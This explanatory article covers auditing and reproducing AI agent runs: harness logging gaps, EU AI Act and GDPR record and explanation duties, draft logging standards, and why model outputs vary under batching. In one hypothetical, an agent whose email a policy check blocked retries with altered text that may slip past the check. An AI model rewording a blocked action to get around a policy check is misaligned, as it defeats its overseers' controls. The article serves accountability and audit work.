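# Auditing and Reproducing the Actions of AI Agents: What Logs and Explanations Can Guarantee

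## What it means to record, repeat and explain an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Agents delete files, send messages and issue payments, so their mistakes have effects outside the conversation. Whoever has to answer for a mistake needs to know what the agent did, whether it would do the same again, and why it acted as it did. Regulators have begun to require some of this information. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) cites the logging and human-oversight duties that the EU AI Act attaches to high-risk systems.

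*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed private data. Even in this ordinary task, something can vary or go unrecorded in at least five places: the input that the software assembles, the model's output, the results that the tools return, any retry, and any human approval.

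### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness controls what the model sees, what it can do, what carries over from one step to the next, and how the system handles errors. An investigation that covers only the model therefore leaves out part of the agent.

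Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a program or querying a database. The harness executes a tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a final message.

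In the office case, the model first receives the employee's instruction and a list of available tools, and it responds with a request for the customer's file. The harness fetches the file and appends it to the model's input. The private data then remains in the input at every later step, including when the model writes the email, unless the harness removes it.

### Where the run can vary or go unrecorded

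An investigator would probably first want the full input the model received, but the company that ran the agent may not have it. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server arranges the instructions, tool definitions and messages into the final prompt and controls the content of the system message. Outside tool servers can also change the list of tools they offer during a run.

Long runs also complicate the record, because a model can take in only so much text at once. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks after each tool result whether the accumulated text has passed a threshold, and compacts it if so. In Codex, compaction replaces the earlier input with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted, so the user cannot read it. Suppose the employee had written "do not quote account details" at the start of a long session. A log of the employee's messages would contain that instruction,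 but would not show whether the model's input still included it when the model drafted the email.

Services also alter what a client sends. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), when a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to any model outside the 5.2 generation, the service drops the reasoning that Fable 5.2 produced, and the request still succeeds. An exact copy of the outgoing request would then differ from what the model received, and no error would indicate this.

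The next source of variation is the model's output. Language models read and write text as tokens, chunks that range from roughly one character to one word. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* gives the example of "ChatGPT is great!", which breaks into six tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system draws one, a step called sampling. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likelier tokens. Near zero, it almost always yields the likeliest one, while higher values give the others more of a chance. The seed is the number that starts the random generator, and the same seed produces the same series of draws. Each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next. If the model gives a 70% probability to a customer's job title and 30% to her name, a single draw can put her name into the email, and the model then generates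 the rest of the sentence from there.

Temperature zero and a fixed seed should therefore give the same text every time, but providers do not promise this. OpenAI's guide offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to developers who fix the seed and all other settings. Each response also includes a fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI reconfigures its systems. Even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* warns of a small chance that responses differ. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers the same two controls, calls some variability under matching conditions "not uncommon". Part of the cause is that the results of calculations on a shared server can depend on how many requests it processes together.

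These controls are also becoming less available. According to Anthropic's notes for developers, Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can reject requests that set a temperature. A user thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and left it out of a newer one, although a forum post is weak evidence of company policy. A log can also record a setting that had no effect. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, states in *Claude 4.7* that temperature settings sent to Claude Opus 4.7 "will be ignored". Khatchadourian (2026) reports in *Replayable Financial Agents* that, in his own experiments, the logs for Anthropic's models mistakenly recorded a temperature of zero when the requests had omitted the setting. An auditor relying on those logs would have wrongly concluded that the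 temperature had been set to zero.

Part of the output may also be unreadable to the company that pays for it. Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Codex receives this reasoning as a summary alongside an encrypted version, and Claude Haiku 5.5 omits the text unless the developer asks for a summary.

Tool results vary because the world changes. Between the email and the complaint, a colleague may have edited the customer's file, or the outside service may have updated its data. Only a stored copy of each result preserves what the agent received, and standard tooling may not keep one. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a document still in development from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for software monitoring, advises monitoring software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default. Tool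 arguments and tool results are also opt-in. A default trace of the office run could therefore contain the name of the lookup tool, the name of the model and the number of tokens, but not which customer's file the agent opened or what the file contained. This default is defensible because the content is bulky and often sensitive, and a log that stored the customer's file in full would create a second copy of the data whose disclosure prompted the complaint.

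Retries and approvals are easier to overlook, because they leave no mark on the final email. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists retry logic among the standard parts of a harness and notes that a retry may eventually switch to another model, so two drafts of one email can come from different models. Nian and colleagues extend their example to a case where the agent first tries to send a different email, a policy check blocks it, the agent tries again with altered text, and a human approves the second version. If the record contains only the customer lookup and the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the run was clean or a retry got around the policy, or what the approving employee saw. Nian and colleagues find that current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks and approvals as identifiable phases.

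### Three questions that come apart

The complaint about the email raises the questions of what happened, whether it would happen again, and why it happened. For agents, a good answer to one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others.

If the company has a perfect record, with every input, output, tool result and approval in order, it can establish that the agent opened a particular file, wrote a particular sentence and sent it at a particular time. The record doesn't show whether the agent would disclose the data in every such run or in one out of a thousand, because the agent's outputs are randomly sampled and the record covers only one run.

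Now suppose the company has no record and tries to find out by running the agent again. Ten clean runs would be only slightly reassuring. If the agent discloses private data in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent, all ten will be clean about 35% of the time. A rerun that discloses the data proves little about the original email either, because the customer's file may have changed in the meantime.

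An experiment by Khatchadourian shows that an agent can reach the same decision through different actions. He gave Claude Sonnet 4 a synthetic data-quality problem, a trade with a negative price, and ran the case three times. The agent decided to quarantine the record every time. In the first run it consulted earlier fixes twice and also called a tool that escalates the problem to a human. In the other two it consulted earlier fixes three times and didn't call the escalation tool. Someone who compared only the decisions would have concluded that the agent behaved the same way each time. Khatchadourian acknowledges that his logs don't establish whether the escalation completed or why the paths diverged.

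Asking the agent doesn't make it any easier to establish why it acted. If asked about the email, the agent might say that the recipient needed the account details to resolve a billing problem. That is a sensible reason, but the model may have produced it afterward without having used it to write the draft. Even a true reason would not establish how often the same thing happens.

### Why ordinary software made them look like one question

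In conventional programming, a developer can usually answer all three questions by reproducing the failure. A program that starts from the same state and receives the same input takes the same steps, so the developer can watch the failure happen, knows that it will recur, and can follow the code to the condition that caused it.

This picture was always somewhat idealized, since ordinary programs also depend on clocks, networks and the timing of parallel tasks. Programmers dealt with this by recording those outside influences and feeding them back in, so that the code determines the rest of the program's behavior. *Good to Go* (2026) traces the practice through the rr debugger, which records a program's execution and plays it back, and web tests that store a server's replies on "cassettes" for later use.

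*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this discipline to agents and shows where the analogy fails. The method records every input that could vary and stores the output of the model call, which it treats as the one irreducible source of variation. But the office agent's disclosure originated in that call. Replaying the run reproduces the sentence with the private data by copying the model's choice from storage, and a developer has no line of code in which to look up the reason for that choice.

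### Record, rerun, replay, explanation

| Term | What it involves | Applied to the email |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Storing the inputs and outputs of the model and the tools as the run proceeds | Preserves the file that the agent opened and the text that it sent, if someone chose to store them |
| Rerun | Starting again from the same point and calling the model anew | Yields a new email, with or without the private data |
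| Replay | Rebuilding the past run from its recording, with stored responses in place of new model calls | Yields the old email again, provided the recording is complete |
| Explanation | Naming the factors that led to the action | Yields a reason for the disclosure, which may be true or merely plausible |

The two kinds of record, traces and audit logs, serve different purposes. A trace is the ordered record of one run, which developers mostly keep for their own debugging. An audit log is meant to let someone other than the operator check later what happened, so it matters whether the operator could have altered it.

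Rerunning an agent is importantly different from replaying a recorded run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives three reasons why a failed run seldom recurs when the model runs afresh: the model's computation is not exactly repeatable, the tools read changing data, and small differences can grow over many steps. A full replay in Chronicle makes no model calls, so it avoids all three problems. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a recorder for agent runs, says that sending the same prompt to a hosted model next month "is a new experiment".

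The literature does not use the word "replay" consistently. Khatchadourian applies it to repeated executions in which the model runs again, and distinguishes live reruns, where the agent also calls its tools again, from controlled ones, where the tool responses stay frozen. *Good to Go* uses it for repeating a recorded sequence of tool calls with new values and no model involved. Three of the five replay modes in *NovaFabric* execute nothing, and the mode named "exact" only reports whether a run meets the preconditions for exact repetition. A vendor's claim that its agent runs are "replayable" is therefore hard to assess until the vendor specifies which parts run again and which come from storage.

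Explanation has a similar split. Raza and colleagues use "interpretability" for insight into a model's internal mechanisms, which mainly serves developers and auditors, and "explainability" for after-the-fact reasons that make sense to the people a decision affects. The customer in the email case wants to know why her data got out and what this means for her. The developer wants to find the step where the run went wrong, which may have come well before the email, for example if the lookup returned more fields than the task required. Raza and colleagues argue that most existing methods explain a single prediction, so they cover only isolated steps of a run. Either kind of explanation can also be clear and persuasive but unfaithful, meaning that it does not name the factors that produced the output. Readers cannot judge faithfulness from the text, so researchers have to test for it experimentally.

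### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing. They define accountability as the goal, which is that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behavior from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

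The distinction matters in practice because the three apply at different times. Auditing starts when the recipient complains about the email. By then the harness has either stored the blocked draft and the approval or failed to, and even a diligent auditor cannot recover evidence that nobody captured. This is why their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which they divide into five dimensions, from the recovery of actions to the integrity of the evidence.

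Nian and colleagues define auditability narrowly. They require a record of the actions that matter to policy, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals, and explicitly do not require one of every internal state of the model. By responsibility, they mean that an action can be traced to a user, an agent, a tool or an approving employee. An office agent could meet the whole definition while its operator still didn't know how often it discloses private data, or what in the model led it to do so. The definition as a whole is also largely untested. *Auditable Agents* is a position paper whose evidence comes from tools that Nian and colleagues built themselves, and they acknowledge that they have not yet taken a deployed system through a complete audit.

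## What laws, regulators and standards ask for

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that the Act never mentions agents by name and that an agent's classification depends on its task, so acting on its own is not alone enough to make it high-risk. Agents that score credit applications, filter résumés, decide on healthcare benefits, price insurance or triage emergency calls fall under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. A separate list, Annex I, covers AI built into products that EU law already regulates.

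The same article's claim that a developer's agent is "probably high-risk" is too sweeping. The office agent in the email case looks up customers and writes messages, and neither task is a listed use. The Act would cover an agent that filtered job applications. Article 6(3) exempts systems that don't materially influence a decision, but a company would struggle to claim this exemption for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results by itself.

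### Duties to keep a record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and let the deployer monitor its operation. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organization that uses it.

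Article 12 specifies the contents of a log for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for the hiring agent, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* states that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The provider therefore has to work out from the three purposes whether to store the full text the model received or only the fact that the agent ranked a candidate ninth.

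Article 13 requires the provider to document how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

That limit matters for agents because the vendor's server may assemble the final prompt, as in Codex. A company could then keep everything it held and still lack the exact input behind a hiring agent's ranking. The vendor may have no duty to supply that input. According to Help Net Security, a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model takes on the provider's obligations for that system, while the model's developer has separate obligations for general-purpose models.

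These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Official Journal published on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and which entered into force three days later. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. Guides written before July 2026, including Help Net Security's, give the old Annex III deadline of August 2, 2026.

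The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI safety components in certain Annex I products if the law for that sector already gives equivalent protection. These articles include the logging requirement and the provider's duty to keep logs. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which systems qualify.

The company with the office agent has one record-keeping duty today, under data protection law. An email that discloses a customer's private data to the wrong person is a personal data breach under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 33 requires the company to document the facts of any breach, its effects and the remedy, and to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It doesn't require the company to have logged the agent's run, so a company without a log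 would have to piece the facts together from the sent email, the customer database and the employee's memory.

### The draft standards

Companies that want to know what a sufficient log contains will probably look to technical standards. A harmonized standard is one that the EU has requested and cited in its Official Journal. Following it is voluntary, but a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

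The European draft standard on logging is prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). In this draft, traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

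This test is fairly modest. Suppose the hiring agent's log identifies the approved version and shows that the agent ranked applicants only for advertised jobs. The log could pass without showing why the agent ranked one qualified applicant below another, or whether it would do so again.

Some details in the draft would be more useful to an investigator. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur. If a recruiter was supposed to approve each rejection and nobody did, a log could record the missing approval as an event.

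If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a hiring agent, this could mean keeping them for much longer than six months, since a pattern of unfair rejections may become visible only after many hiring rounds.

The European draft builds on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German technology association, reports that logs under this international draft must capture errors, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalations, along with context such as timestamps and component identifiers. Such a log would help with the email case, where a retry may have bypassed a policy check.

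How the draft treats the ordinary steps of an agent's run is less clear. The table of contents in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German edition of the draft, lists a user's request and its result among the triggers for logging, along with software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks and model drift. It has no heading for tool calls. An agent may make dozens of tool calls between the request and the result, and an auditor would need logs of these calls to find where a run went wrong.

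The international draft also doesn't impose a fixed format, according to VDE. This lets it fit very different systems, from medical devices to chatbots. But two companies could follow it and still produce logs that no single tool can read, so an auditor would have to learn each company's format first.

Neither document is final. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international draft had reached its final-draft stage and the European one enquiry, when national standards bodies review and comment on a text. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed both as under development. CEN plans to publish its standard on May 30, 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties begin.

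That schedule may slip. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the law itself. As of October 2026, only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had been published, and the logging standards were still outstanding. Companies designing logs now are therefore working from the wording of Article 12 and from drafts that may change.

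### Rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people, rather than regulators, a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that affects them and of the main elements of that decision. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system, except those for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

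Under Article 86, a rejected job applicant could ask the employer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer could describe the system's role largely from a good record, which would show that the agent read and ranked the application and whether a recruiter reviewed the ranking. The main elements are harder to explain. If the recruiter rejected everyone below tenth place, the employer needs to know why the agent ranked this applicant eleventh, and Article 86 doesn't specify how closely the employer must examine the model to find out.

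The starting date of this right is also uncertain. According to Mondaq, the postponement covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so by that account it still applies from the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in Chapter III, Section 1, and don't apply until December 2027. An employer could therefore respond to a request today by arguing that its hiring agent isn't yet legally a high-risk system.

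If the agent rejected the applicant with no real human involvement, the applicant already has another right, under Article 15 of the GDPR, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment had worked.

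The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

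The case concerned a credit score, but the reasoning also matters for agents. A company couldn't satisfy the ruling by sending the applicant a complete trace of several hundred tool calls, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The word "actually" also seems to rule out giving a plausible reason that played no part in the ranking, although the company may have no easy way to tell whether a reason played a part.

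The Court suggested that a company could explain the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This is simple for a conventional scoring formula, because the company can change the income and compute the score again. But an agent's output can vary even when its input stays the same. Suppose the hiring agent rejects an application in 30% of runs, whatever the applicant's work history. If the company reran a rejected application once with a longer work history, the agent would accept it 70% of the time, and the company might wrongly tell the applicant that her work history was the reason for the rejection. The company would need to run each version many times to find out whether the change made a difference.

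The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes similar distinctions in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is voluntary, covers AI in general and creates no rights. The framework associates transparency with what happened in a system, explainability with how the system made a decision, and interpretability with why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. It treats reliability separately, as performing as required under given conditions. An agent could be reliable in this sense and still take a different path on every run.

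| Text | Status | What it asks for | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Record: automatic logging of relevant events | The contents of the log, except for remote biometric identification |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 19 and 26 | Binding from the same dates | Record: guidance on reading the logs, and at least six months' retention | Who keeps the data that only the model vendor holds |
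| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Binding, with an uncertain start in practice | Explain: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | How far the explanation must go into the model |
| GDPR, Article 15, as read in C-203/22 | Binding now | Explain: the procedure and principles actually applied | How to establish these for a language model |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Binding now | Record: the facts, effects and remedy of a data breach | Whether to log the agent's run in advance |
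| CEN draft prEN 18229-1 | Voluntary, at enquiry stage | Record: enough to reconstruct how the system functioned | The level of traceability, which the provider determines |
| ISO/IEC draft 24970 | Voluntary, at final-draft stage in June 2026 | Record: errors, retries, fallbacks and context | The format of the log |
| NIST *AI Risk Management Framework* | Voluntary | Record and explain: what happened, how and why | Methods for answering these questions about an agent |

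### Tamper-proof logs and repeatable outputs

Some guides for developers go further than the law. Help Net Security concedes that Article 12 doesn't use the word "tamper-proof", but argues that logs that someone could alter undetected have no value as evidence. It recommends signing each of the agent's actions with a key that the agent doesn't hold and linking each signature to the previous one, so that a later change to any entry breaks the chain. The article's author is building a project that does this, and so has an interest in the conclusion.

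The concern is reasonable, because an operator facing a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover has a motive to edit the record. But an unsigned log still has some value. In the email case, an investigator could compare the company's log with the recipient's copy of the email and with the records of the outside service that the agent queried. If they agreed, that would be evidence that the log is accurate on those points.

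The wording of Article 12 doesn't support the article's further claim that any implementation of its signing pattern would satisfy the provision's intent. Article 12 requires logs that capture events relevant to its three purposes, and a signature has no bearing on whether they do. If the hiring agent's log contained only the model's name and the number of tokens, signing every entry would prove that nobody had changed the token counts, but a regulator still couldn't see whom the agent had rejected.

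The final standards may require more protection than the Act does. CEN's draft has a clause on log protection and defines integrity as accuracy and completeness. According to VDE's summary, the international draft relies on rules about who may read, write or delete logs, and requires secure backups for logs that a company must keep long term. Access rules can stop an ordinary employee from altering an entry, but they offer less assurance against the operator, which decides who has access.

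Article 12 doesn't require repeatable outputs either. It covers recording events, and CEN interprets traceability as reconstructing how the system functioned from its logs, which doesn't involve running it again. The international draft's table of contents has a heading for traceability but none for repeating a run.

Article 15 comes closest to such a demand. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This concerns the quality of performance over time, so it doesn't require identical outputs. A hiring agent that puts two equally qualified applicants in a different order on different days might well comply. An agent that shortlists a strong applicant on Monday and rejects the same application on Tuesday would be harder to defend. A log of either day's run alone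 wouldn't reveal the problem, so the provider would have to run the agent many times on the same applications and measure how often its decisions change.

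## Why one model call varies, and laboratory tests of exact repetition

The same input can produce different text even at temperature zero, where no random draw remains. This also happens when developers run an open model on their own hardware. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

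### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, a kind of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits. The format can hold 1,230 and 23.4 exactly. Their sum, 1,253.4, needs five digits, so the computer stores it as 1,250.

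Since the computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the result. Take the numbers 0.1 and 1e20, which is how programmers write a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In exact arithmetic, both lines equal 0.1. But 0.1 + 1e20 has 22 digits, and the usual format keeps about 16, so the 0.1 is lost in the first line and subtracting 1e20 leaves zero. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1.

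This example is extreme, but smaller discrepancies are common. Thinking Machines added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, all very close to zero. A language model does far more addition than this. To produce one token, it multiplies many large tables of numbers, called matrices, and each entry in a product can be the sum of thousands of terms.

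### How server load changes the order

Rounding makes the same calculation give different results on different occasions only if something changes the order of the additions.

In an older account, the variation comes from concurrent threads. Models mostly run on GPUs, processors with many cores that work at the same time. If each core adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, an operation called an atomic add, the additions happen in the order the cores finish, which can differ from run to run.

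Thinking Machines argues that atomic adds are rarely the reason a model call varies. Its engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bitwise identical results every time, although many cores were working at once. Kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, usually avoid the race between cores by giving each core a whole sum to complete or by combining the partial sums in a fixed order. A forward pass, the calculation that leads from the input to the next token, typically contains no atomic adds.

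The batch, the group of requests that a server computes together, does change. Nearly every service batches requests because this makes much better use of the hardware. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the size of the batch affects a sum of four numbers, a + b + c + d. With only one request, the kernel splits the sum between two cores to keep both busy, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits.

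Other users' requests affect only how the kernel divides the work, and no data passes between requests. The system can look deterministic to its operator, because sending exactly the same set of requests again would reproduce every output. It can still look random to a customer, who controls only one request while the number of others on the server changes from moment to moment. Thinking Machines expects the same effect on other kinds of processor, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to GPUs.

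### From a rounding difference to a different text

A difference in the last digits usually has no visible effect, because the most likely token is much more probable than the others. But it can change the output when two tokens are almost equally probable. Suppose the office agent is drafting its email, and the model gives the customer's name a probability of 41.0001% and her job title 41.0000%. A small rounding difference can reverse their order. At temperature zero, the email then contains her job title instead of her name, and the model generates the rest of the text based on that choice.

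To measure this, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

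In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern over a wider range of requests. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answer 350 requests one at a time, then again while the server batched them under load. Usually, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. Almost none matched after it. Their measure counts matching tokens, so it doesn't show how often the meaning changed. The two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace, for example, are worded differently but both correct. Variation is more likely to do harm in an agent, because a single different token in a tool call can open a different file.

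Reasoning models' outputs vary more easily, because a long chain of thought gives a near tie more chances to occur. In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, varied by up to 9% when only the system's configuration changed, such as the batch size or the number of GPUs, according to Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. The model always took the most likely token, so random sampling didn't cause the variation. Zhao and colleagues add that calculating with more digits reduced the divergence in that study but didn't eliminate it.

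Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on the 2024 competition and changed only the number of GPUs that shared each layer of the model. Accuracy varied by more than 4%. The competition has 30 problems, so this difference is little more than one problem and does not show that rounding makes models unreliable at mathematics. But a company comparing two versions of an agent could easily mistake a difference of this size for an improvement.

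The effect is probably larger in mixture-of-experts models, which now include most of the leading models. In these models, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks. If a rounding difference changes the router's selection, the token goes through different calculations, so the results differ in more than their last digits.

### Kernels that always add in the same order

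The most direct remedy is batch invariance, which means that every kernel adds the numbers for a request in the same order regardless of how many other requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines rewrote the three kinds of operation that add up long series of numbers in a typical model. Two of these, normalization and matrix multiplication, were relatively simple. For both, the engineers chose one way of dividing the work and used it for every batch size, which leaves some cores idle when the batch is small.

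Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, is harder to make repeatable because the text grows as the model writes. Ordinary kernels split a long text into however many equal pieces will keep the cores busy, so a 1,000-token text might become four pieces of 250 under one load and a different number under another. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, so the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The kernel also has to give the same result whether the server processes a prompt all at once or in parts.

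With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Matrix multiplication alone was about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's standard library. The time to process 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU rose from 26 seconds to 42, and an earlier version took 55. Thinking Machines says it had not put much effort into optimization.

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running models, have since added deterministic modes built on this approach. Gond and colleagues tested SGLang's mode with Llama-3.1-8B on NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Across several workloads of 4,096 requests, the deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than the ordinary mode. When requests arrived at 12 per second, it increased the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds.

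They also found that a single request for a repeatable answer can slow down all the others in its batch. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. This gives hosted services a commercial reason not to offer repeatability as an option, since it would also slow down responses for customers who don't need it.

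### When the number of GPUs changes

Changing the number of GPUs that share a model can change its output, even with batch-invariant kernels. Operators often split the matrices of each layer among several GPUs, an arrangement called tensor parallelism. Each GPU adds up its share of a sum, and the GPUs then combine their partial totals. Two GPUs group the numbers differently from four, so the rounding differs even when the batch stays the same.

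Zhang and colleagues solve this with a kernel that adds neighboring pairs of partial results, then pairs of those sums, until one total remains. The pattern is the same for any number of GPUs, and only the point at which the sums move between GPUs changes.

The tests covered 12 configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes, and used a fixed seed so that random sampling could not cause differences. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B in its ordinary form produced a different output in each configuration, for a total of 12 per problem. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average to 7.87 different outputs per problem. With the tournament pattern added, all 12 configurations produced the same output for every problem. The result held for three other models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters and ran in nine configurations.

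Repeatability across configurations slowed responses more than repeatability across batch sizes did. On four NVIDIA H20 GPUs, Qwen3-8B took 22% to 63% longer than usual to respond. SGLang's batch-invariant kernels accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of this increase, and the new pattern accounted for the rest.

This work would help an auditor mainly if the operator had moved to different servers since the incident. If the office agent's model ran on eight GPUs in March and on four in June, rerunning it in June from a perfect record of the March input could still produce a different email without such kernels.

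### Controlling the batch instead of the kernels

LLM-42 and CoRun keep most of the fast, ordinary kernels. They rely on the fact that these kernels always add numbers in the same order for a given batch size, and that a request's position in the batch usually makes no difference.

Gond and colleagues built LLM-42 around a check that follows generation:

1. The server generates tokens in the ordinary way, alongside whatever other requests are present.
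2. After a set number of tokens, it recomputes them in a batch whose size never varies, so this second calculation always adds in the same order.
3. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens to the user. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the difference, takes the recomputed token at that position, discards the rest and continues from there.
4. It also replaces the intermediate results that it had stored for these tokens, which could otherwise carry the earlier rounding differences into later ones.

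The check is fast because a model can recompute many existing tokens at once but must generate new ones one at a time. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the ordinary speed of 931. LLM-42 runs the check only on requests that require repeatability. When every request required it, LLM-42 still outperformed SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload.

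Zhao and colleagues got less favorable results for LLM-42, which was slower in their tests than batch-invariant kernels when every request needed repeatable output. The server discarded 18% of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B, 24% with the larger Qwen3-32B, and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Zhao and colleagues have a competing system to promote, but Gond and colleagues tested only one small model without a router. The higher discard rates are probably the better guide for the largest current models.

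Their own system, CoRun, prevents the batch from varying. It processes each prompt by itself, then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256 places, filling any empty places with dummy entries. Each request also has its own random-number generator, so a fixed seed gives the same draws wherever the request sits in the batch. CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode on three large models: Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hy3.

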